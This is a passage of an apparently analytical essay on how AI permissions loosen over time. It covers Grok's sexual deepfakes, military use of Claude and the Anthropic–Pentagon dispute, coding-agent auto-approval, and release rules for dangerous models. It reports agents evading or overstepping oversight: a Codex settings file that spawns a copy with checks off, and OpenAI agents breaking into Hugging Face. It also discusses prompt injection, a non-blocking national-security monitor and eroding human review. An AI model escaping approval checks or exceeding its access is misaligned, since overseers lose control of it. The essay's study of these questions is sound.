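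Meanwhile, OpenAI became stricter with younger users. On 18 August 2026 it began to release ChatGPT for Teens (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Users get this version automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI had already blocked romantic and sexual roleplay for minors. The new version is also not supposed to use romantic language, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, who is responsible for youth and families at OpenAI, said the company wanted to avoid "blurring the line" between a tool and a human relationship.

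This is not necessarily a retreat from the adult mode, because OpenAI has to know which users are adults before it can treat them differently, and ChatGPT for Teens gives it a way to separate them at large scale. If it works, it will remove one of the main obstacles to allowing erotica for adults. The same restriction can protect teenagers and make adult erotica easier to permit, much as a credible ban on face recognition can make it easier for a council to buy cameras.

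### Treating adults as adults

xAI and OpenAI used almost the same argument for allowing sexual content for adults. xAI instructed Grok to treat users as adults and not to moralize, and told it that there were no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. Musk and Altman both pointed out that society already lets adults watch films that it keeps from children. This is an equality argument, namely that it is inconsistent to refuse chatbot users what cinema customers can have.

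An equality argument can create a slippery slope if the next step looks just as hard to refuse, as it may within fiction. Once a company allows erotica because adults can decide for themselves, it needs another reason to refuse violent erotica, and xAI did not look for one. But the argument does not extend to sexual images of real people, since the person pictured may also be an adult and nobody has asked for her consent. Respect for adults' choices is therefore a reason to allow erotic fiction and to forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent. The EU's new consent test follows the same reasoning.

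There is a good case for permitting lawful adult material on these terms. Erotic fiction is legal in most democracies, and many people read and write it. A novelist who asks for help with a sex scene harms nobody if the characters are imaginary. Broad filters may also wrongly refuse a question about sexual health or a painting of a nude because it resembles something forbidden. When a careful company refuses a request, the user can go to a site with fewer safeguards, where minors can get in more easily.

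Most objections to A itself concern minors and dependence. Age estimates will sometimes mistake a teenager for an adult, and a company can design a sexual relationship with a chatbot to keep people talking. The instructions for Ani, which the Washington Post obtained, told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. A company could offer erotic stories without designing a chatbot to behave this way. Written erotica also carries less risk of leading to B than images do, because a model that only writes cannot undress the person in a photograph.

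### Whether adult content led to the fake images

xAI publicly allowed sexual content first, launching the Spicy setting in August 2025, and the flood of fake sexual images of real people followed in December. But people were already making such images before August. A worker on Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" people were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that the software complied about 90% of the time. A post on X about such responses had more than 27 million views in June. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, also dates the abuse from the summer.

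B can also occur when a company does not permit A. In December 2025 WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures, although neither company offered an adult mode. OpenAI told the magazine that it had relaxed some of its limits that year on showing adult bodies in nonsexual situations. This looks like a small slippery slope from a reasonable change to an abusive use, but nobody reported anything close to three million images.

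Weak safeguards explain much of the difference. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities, and sometimes could not find out whom to tell at xAI. X's filters detected child abuse material mainly by matching it against known images, which does not work on new ones. xAI then put the editor inside a social network, where the results spread immediately. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, called it "completely unlike" any other image-altering service.

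xAI's choice of market position is a common cause of both A and B. Musk wanted Grok to be edgier than its rivals and to catch up with them, so the company released sexual features and did not spend much on limiting them. It was under some of the same competitive pressure that leads other developers to relax their safety rules. If xAI had never offered the Spicy setting but had released the same photo editor with the same filters, most of the bikini pictures would probably have appeared anyway.

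Permitting nude images of imaginary adults may still have worsened the problem of nude images of real people, because training a model to draw nude adults also gives it much of the skill needed to make fake nudes of real ones. It also makes filtering harder. A filter that blocks all nudity only has to recognize nudity, but one that allows it for imaginary adults also has to judge whether the person is real and how old they are. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, warned in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) that a company without a hard line gets "a more complex problem with more gray areas". This resembles Volokh's administration-cost slope, except that xAI failed to apply the distinction rather than deciding to give it up.

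Normalization may have encouraged users to make these requests. They made them in public and coached one another on wording, so a newcomer would have seen many people doing the same thing without being punished. That could have made it seem acceptable, but no one has tested whether it did. A simpler explanation for the requests is that the feature was free, easy to use and right under the photos.

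OpenAI's adult mode would be a better test of whether permitting erotica leads to sexual deepfakes, if the company ever releases it. OpenAI has more safety staff and has ruled out sexual deepfakes from the start. Researchers could send ChatGPT the same requests to alter photos of consenting volunteers before and after the launch, and count how many it fulfils. If the number didn't rise, it would suggest that a company can permit erotica without making it easier to abuse real people.

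## Military use of commercial AI models

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, nearly two years before it said it would allow erotica for adults. Google, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, loosened their limits on military work over the following thirteen months. By March 2026 American forces were using commercial models in their war against Iran.

In this case, the permitted use is analysis, such as summarizing intelligence reports for military and intelligence agencies, and the riskier one is helping them choose targets. Critics also fear a further step, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic refused to permit that step or the mass surveillance of Americans, and in 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted the company.

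### How the written limits changed

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to recognize objects in drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* points out that such recognition could also help people select targets for drone strikes. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published principles that ruled out weapons but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

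| Company | Earlier limit | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018: no weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | February 2025: no list of banned uses; oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
| OpenAI | Until January 2024: no "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | From January 2024: users may not harm people or "develop or use weapons" |
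| Meta | July 2023: no use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | November 2024: the same ban, with an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors |
| Anthropic | June 2024: selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence, but not design or use weapons or conduct "malicious cyber operations" | By January 2026: Pentagon users may also conduct offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

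Google's change was the largest. Under the 2018 pledge, an outsider could check whether a contract involved a weapon. Checking whether a contract breaks "widely accepted principles" is much harder, because governments disagree about what international law requires of military AI.

OpenAI's new wording allowed every kind of military work except work on weapons, though keeping that ban made the change look small. The company said it was already helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes whose purposes included "warfighting".

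Days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted a Llama model, Meta kept its ban on military use but exempted American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Anyone can download Llama, so the ban had only stopped people who chose to obey it, probably including those contractors.

Anthropic loosened its limits on military use in at least two steps. Its first exceptions, in 2024, covered little more than analysis. A year and a half later it allowed offensive cyber operations, although it may never have considered government-authorized operations "malicious". By then it had also narrowed its ban on designing or using weapons to a ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

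### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

At first the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to all the department's contracts for AI services.

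Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Both sides said they did not want these uses, so they were arguing about whether a supplier could forbid them.

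On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either blacklist it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a risk. But the next day, the official negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

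Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to blacklist a company that refused these uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

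Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The company remains shut out of military contracts. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

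### What is known about Claude and Maven

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, so Claude was still in use under the phase-out. American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes.

Officials and courts have confirmed some of this military use. In an April order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Washington appeals court wrote that the department had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they used Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons to strike them. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has also admitted in a lawsuit that it used xAI's Grok for strikes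 on Iran.

Claude's exact role is known only from press reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them, which is clearly B. Prensa Libre mentions only the analysis of intelligence data, which may be only A.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Klare gives a total of more than 170. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, old targeting data may have led to the strike, since the school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary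 Guard.

Accounts conflict on whether AI contributed to the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to a discussion on Science Friday. O'Connor cites press reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and there is no public evidence that Claude picked out the school.

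Amodei said in June that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objects that he could not know whether the military had followed the principle without knowing how it had used Claude. That is fair, although the military also maintains that people make the final decisions.

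### Why the limits moved

The cost-lowering slope is a better explanation of how Claude got into Maven than of why the military used AI to choose targets. By 2026 Claude had passed the security reviews and was part of several military systems. An officer who already used it to sort intelligence reports could ask it to rank the sites mentioned in them, with no new purchase and perhaps no new software. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target date for removing Claude because it was built into so many systems.

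But the Pentagon was working on Maven years before Claude existed, and it continued after Google left. It also had Grok during the war. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October. If Anthropic had refused all military work in 2024, AI-assisted targeting would probably have come anyway, perhaps somewhat later, so p0, in the notation of the first section, was already high.

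Another possibility is that each company's change made the next one easier. OpenAI moved first, then Anthropic, Meta and Google. That order is weak evidence, because it could also have arisen if each company was responding separately to the same customer. Better evidence comes from the meeting on 24 February, when Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. The other companies' willingness had become an argument against Anthropic's limits and made the threat to replace Claude believable.

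OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic, and the quarrel was partly about Anthropic's public criticism. But if the safeguards were as empty as Amodei claimed, OpenAI had given up limits that Anthropic was trying to defend. The full contract would help to establish which account is correct.

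It is hard to tell whether employees got used to military work. The 2018 letter at Google had more than 3,000 signatures, while fewer than 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter against military contracts in 2024. But the second letter came from a much smaller workforce, and Google had dismissed dozens of people that spring after protests over a contract with Israel, so some employees who still objected may have kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor, which suggests they were not indifferent. There is even less evidence about customers.

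Government demand is the obvious common cause, and it explains the events of 2026 best. The Pentagon wrote the "any lawful use" clause, set the deadline and punished the company that refused. But OpenAI, Meta and Google had all loosened their rules before the Pentagon demanded that clause in autumn 2025. The government also wanted Google's technology in 2018, and Google turned it down. By 2024 the models were more useful, competition was stronger and several companies wanted government contracts. Those contracts may give the companies a reason to lobby for looser limits, which would be a political-power slope.

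Demand made some form of B likely, and the earlier permissions helped determine who supplied it and how soon. Normalization has the weakest support of the four explanations.

### The case for leaving it to elected governments

When Google dropped its pledge in 2025, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. If authoritarian governments are going to use these tools in war, a democracy that refuses to may be less able to defend itself or its allies. Better analysis could also save lives, for instance by showing a planner that a building on an old target list is now a school. Amodei accepts much of this argument. Anthropic sold Claude to the military, and he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

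Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. MeriTalk reports that after the appeals court refused in April to suspend the blacklisting, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of something the mission depends on. The court's majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

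Part of this worry rests on a mistake about the technology. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the government's public health agency. But removing two clauses from a contract would not change the model's training, and the Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model.

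The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations. An official said that Anthropic proposed something like this in December 2025, when it suggested that the department call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The argument is weaker against limits agreed in advance, because a government that dislikes them can buy from someone else. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

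If a contract allows every lawful use, its limits can also shift, because a legislature can change the law and an administration can reinterpret it. If American law has not caught up with AI surveillance, as Amodei argues, such a contract permits uses that legislators never considered.

### Limits that a supplier cannot check

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits even while the Pentagon accepted them. The US District Court called them "a purely contractual limit", and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor in the version of Claude made for national-security users records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. A company in this position could permit one use and forbid a riskier one, yet never learn whether its customer had moved from the first to the second.

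The ban on autonomous warfare has a further weakness, because human judgement can shrink while the contract stays the same. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Individual decisions could have taken longer, since many people work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war. But if officers approve recommendations faster and faster, the result may come close to what the ban was meant to prevent without breaking its wording. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has also warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgement.

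This resembles small-change tolerance, except that the small changes are in how people work, and outsiders may not see them. It is a reason to doubt narrow permissions, but it does not show that they are useless. The Pentagon probably would not have spent months trying to remove two clauses that it expected to ignore. Officers can cite a written ban when they object to an order, and a court or legislative committee can compare the ban with the facts.

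Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. The department could give an independent inspector the prompts, the risk scores and records of how long officers spent on each target. The inspector could then report to Congress how often people rejected the software's recommendations. This would not give Anthropic or any other supplier a say in the operation.

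## AI agents that act without asking

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how carefully officers read a target recommendation before they approve it. Programmers who use AI agents also approve a machine's proposals, often dozens of times a day and usually with far less at stake. The companies that make the agents have published figures on how programmers handle these approvals.

A coding agent is an AI model that can read files, change them and run commands on a computer. When a user asks it to fix a bug in a website, the model reads the code and proposes a command, such as one that runs the site's tests. The software around the model shows the command to the user, who approves or rejects it, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Users can change a setting to let a whole class of actions run without approval, such as all edits to files in the project folder, or to turn off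 nearly all approval requests. A sandbox is a separate safeguard that limits what a command can reach, for instance by cutting it off from the internet.

Here, A is letting an agent take routine actions without asking, and B is letting it do almost anything without a person reviewing it first, including actions that can't be undone.

### From approving each step to automatic review

When OpenAI released its coding agent Codex in April 2025, it asked by default before changing any file or running any command that did more than read. A year later, Codex could by default edit files and run commands inside its sandbox, and asked only when it needed to go outside. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, still asked before every file change and command in March 2026. Both products let users switch off approval, and Anthropic called its option "dangerously skip permissions".

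That spring each company added a mode in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user.

| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2026 | Claude Code | "Auto mode" opens to team customers as a preview |
| Late April 2026 | Codex | OpenAI releases "Auto-review" |
| 10 July 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode opens to all users |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on individual and team plans |
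| By November 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode is the usual default on every plan |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents the new mode as a compromise between the old default and having no checks. The old default was safe, but it kept people from starting a large task and walking away, and some turned off the checks altogether.

OpenAI gave much the same reason. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argued that constant requests for approval make people less safe, because users switch to full access, write rules that allow too much, or approve commands they don't understand. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

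With Auto-review, Codex interrupted people about 200 times less often. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted someone without Auto-review. The reviewing model approved 713 of these, and only 3 ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that can eventually have the same permissions as employees. They said this was not yet possible but might be as soon as late 2026.

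Agents also began to work in teams. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* noted that many of the most advanced agents of the previous year had run as a single conversation, while newer systems had several agents working for hours. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewing model in auto mode also checks messages between agents. A user may therefore not see the instruction or the resulting action.

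Claude Code also makes it easy for users to stop approving each action. When a command needs approval, one option approves it and switches to auto mode. When a user approves a plan, the first option usually switches to auto mode too.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's February study followed Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run everything without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns (the work Claude does between one instruction and its next stop) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

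Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger was not among the common reasons, although a few of the corrections may have caught something dangerous.

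Longer turns also contain more actions that people might interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people and found that one instruction led to about 5 actions for a novice and 12 for an expert. If long-time users' turns grow in the same proportion, interruptions fell from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only a rough check, because this study grouped people by how much they seemed to know about the task, while the study of interruptions grouped them by how many sessions they had completed.

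The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Anyone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have been happy to hand over control from the start, while more cautious people may have used the tool less or stopped using it. Anthropic also points out that new users had to approve every action by default, so some may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

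Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it then fell somewhat. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures may be too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

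By the summer, many users had given up most of their control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run some commands without asking. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

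People approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". But a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

Anthropic therefore ran a better test. It had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one request was replaced with an obviously dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

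These testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change that makes its product more convenient. But indifference alone would not explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. Habit or boredom could explain it, and either would be a problem for a safeguard that depends on people reading what they approve.

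### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After some earlier flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings, which was not supposed to happen. But those shuttles had come back safely, and engineers and managers came to treat some erosion as an acceptable risk. A departure from a rule can become the new rule if it causes no accident, even if everyone involved thinks they are being careful.

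In a 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. The programmer Simon Willison endorsed his argument that December in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). As he explains the theory, when organizations get away with relaxing their standards, the unsafe attitude becomes part of their culture. Willison had long worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. No such attack had yet caused a famous economic disaster, and he wondered whether anybody would care until one did.

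This could happen to an individual. Suppose one session in 1,000 ends with a serious loss, such as a deleted customer database. About 47% of people who have completed 750 sessions would never have seen one (0.999^750 ≈ 0.47). They could easily conclude that the agent was safe, which would be an erroneous-evaluation slope on a small scale. People learn about common mistakes, such as code that fails its tests, much faster than they learn about rare disasters.

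Claude Code fits Vaughan's theory in one respect. Users broke the rule that a person should check each command, and Anthropic then cited their habits as a reason to change the rule. But Anthropic also replaced the check people were skipping with a new one, whereas NASA kept flying with much the same joints. For the quarter of sessions that started without permission checks, auto mode would be more restrictive. It also sets aside the broad permission rules that users had written for themselves.

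Auto mode reduces protection only for people who had been reading every command, and Anthropic admits that for them it is "arguably a regression". Judging by the test, they would have to catch about nine in ten dangerous commands to do better than the software. Some careful engineers may manage that on systems they know well.

The companies argue that people turn the checks off when an agent asks about everything. If so, refusing to offer automatic review makes people more likely to run agents without checks, and offering it could prevent this. The companies could test the argument by comparing the share of sessions that start without checks before and after auto mode becomes the default. If the share hardly falls, auto mode has mainly replaced careful review by users.

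Permissions have sometimes tightened as well. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Daniel Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex lost its "full-auto" option in August 2026 and began to block file requests when it could not tell whether its rules allowed them. In September OpenAI's documentation still recommended asking for approval for most tasks, and users of the desktop app had to enable automatic review in the settings before they could choose it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also tightened permissions in its own research environment after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

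OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and both worry about approval fatigue, but they chose different defaults. Competition and better models may push both towards more automation, but a company evidently still has some choice about how far to go and how soon.

### Whether the tools have earned it

Perhaps people give agents more freedom because they have learned what the agents can do. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Similarly, a manager checks a new employee's work more closely than that of someone who has done the job well for a year.

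Anthropic's study of expertise supports this reading to some extent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the task got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. Novices had successes confirmed by tests or other firm evidence in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. So the people who let Claude do the most between instructions tended to be those best able to judge its work. But a session can succeed and still expose a password, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people were overlooking dangers.

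Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The test results support the claim about requiring approval. An engineer who reads a finished change and runs its tests may learn more about it than one who approved each action while the agent was writing it. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes software engineers moving towards this kind of checking, in which the agent supplies evidence such as passing tests and screenshots.

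This works well when mistakes are easy to reverse, as they usually are in unreleased code. It does not help with a deleted database or a leaked password. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% looked irreversible. That is one in every 125, and a single instruction in Claude Code sometimes sets off more than 100 actions.

People also have to be present to intervene. Anthropic mentions that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents in auto mode overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning. That may be sensible for research code, but nobody is watching while the agents run, so "position to intervene" does not describe this arrangement very well.

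The agent can also stop and ask. In the February study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic counted this as an important form of oversight. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode, which is now the default, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask. People who rely on Claude to speak up when it is unsure may therefore be relying on questions that have become less common.

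### Telling learning from complacency

Rising automatic approval could mean that users are learning or that they are becoming complacent, so better evidence would have to come from what they choose to allow. Users who are learning should relax about harmless actions but stay strict about dangerous ones, while users who are becoming complacent will relax about both. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions, which is some sign of learning. Rules that allow any Python program suggest complacency, because they treat a program that counts words the same as one that deletes files.

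The best-known laboratory evidence that standards erode gradually did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiment, so it can't settle the question. Anthropic's test with planted commands could be adapted to settle it. Researchers could show consenting programmers a fake dangerous command while they work on their own projects, at around their tenth, hundredth and seven-hundredth sessions. Catching as many as before while approving harmless commands faster would mean the programmers had learned where to look, while catching fewer would mean they had become complacent. Following the same people would also remove the problem that heavy users may have been different from the start.

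Researchers could also look at how people respond to changes in the agent. People who keep track of its reliability should give it more freedom soon after a real improvement and take some back after a bad mistake. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, and concluded that better models were not the only cause. This is slight evidence against the idea that users were responding to each model's reliability, though they may take weeks to trust an improved model more. Studying what users do after a near miss would be more informative, because complacent people would soon go back to their old settings.

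Anthropic compared sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and flagged sessions are not typical. A fairer comparison is possible because the default changed to auto mode on individual and team plans in August and on business plans later. If serious accidents per 1,000 sessions fell on each kind of plan soon after its default changed, auto mode would probably be the reason.

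If people do become complacent, going back to approval at every step would not help much, because they had already stopped reading those requests. It might work better for agents to ask only about actions that can't be undone, and rarely enough that people still pay attention.

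## Releasing models with dangerous capabilities

In this section, A is releasing a model that might help someone do serious harm, and B is releasing a more dangerous model, or a similar one with weaker safeguards. A developer that sells access to an AI model but keeps its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can still add filters, turn customers away or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, because other people will have copied them.

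OpenAI and Anthropic have both written stopping rules for models with dangerous capabilities. The rules set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and specify what it must do if those safeguards are not ready. But each company can change its own rules.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the largest in November. In the meantime it gave a few universities early access so they could study possible misuse.

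By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University researchers had also published their own version of the largest model in August, so withholding the original no longer achieved much.

OpenAI became more restrictive after it released GPT-2. It kept the weights of GPT-3 (2020) private and sold access through its own servers, and it did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. It did this for commercial as well as safety reasons. This history counts against seeing GPT-2 as the first step down a slippery slope, even though the public can now use far more capable models. If GPT-2's release made later ones easier to justify, it probably did so by making warnings less believable. Many researchers had called OpenAI's fears exaggerated, and the uneventful release seemed to prove them right, although a weak model's harmlessness is poor evidence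 that a stronger one is harmless.

### The first releases under biological safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters that block dangerous answers about weapons, and security measures meant to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

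Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, and under its policy it had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent under its safeguards for "High" biological capability. Both companies added protections for a more capable model, as they had promised.

These safeguards also made later models easier to release. OpenAI expected in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that most releases would need few safeguards beyond those it had already built. This is a cost-lowering slope, though a harmless one if the old safeguards work equally well on the new model. They might not if the new model is better at helping people get round filters, or if it can help experts as well as novices.

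Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a safety document, called a system card, that treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the kind of testing behind the judgement would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

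In eighteen months, a capability that first called for exceptional precautions became an expected feature of a leading model. This is a kind of normalization, but the policy was designed to allow it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not want to prohibit dangerous models, only to release them with appropriate precautions. Whether one release has made the next too easy depends on whether the precautions kept pace with the models' capabilities.

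### How Anthropic's policy changed

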